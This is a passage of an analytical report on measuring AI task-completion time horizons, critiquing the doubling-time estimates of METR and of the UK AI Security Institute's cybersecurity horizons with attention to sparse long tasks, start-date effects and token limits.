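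Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled to match METR's scale, accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. Their own horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight line uses an AI model's results at all task lengths, so the flat range has a limited effect on it. METR's trend may therefore track growing ability well even where its values in minutes are wrong.

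Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that f could again become flat or unusually steep for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it becomes flat, horizons could suddenly grow faster even if the AI models themselves don't improve any faster.

### AISI's cybersecurity horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a separate series of cybersecurity horizons that has many of the same problems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on 80% horizons and uses tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest.

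Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI has only a few human baselines for them. It warns that a larger set of long tasks could raise or lower the horizons, depending on how hard those tasks were for AI.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based only on models since late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. AISI describes this as an acceleration but doesn't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of the period it chose.

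A similar series suggests that the estimated doubling time can depend heavily on the starting date. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professionals. It found that AI horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both figures come from the same set of results, so a later starting date could also account for much of AISI's change. The shorter doubling time may still describe recent growth correctly, but it doesn't mean that growth became twice as fast between November and February.

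AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This test can't detect an error in the tasks or human times, because they are the same whichever model is left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview passed the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Because the models almost never failed, AISI can't tell how quickly their success rates would fall on longer tasks, so the upper limits of their horizon estimates are very high. AISI says it isn't clear whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend.

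AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the results comparable. Without the limit, agents fail too rarely for AISI to calculate their horizons. But the newest models gain the most from larger token budgets, so the limit probably shortens their horizons more than those of older models and makes growth look slower.

For comparison, AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's and METR's series use different tasks, so a few unusual tasks are less likely to explain the fast growth in both. But the two series cover many of the same models and have few human baselines for their longest tasks. If experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, both series could exaggerate recent growth.
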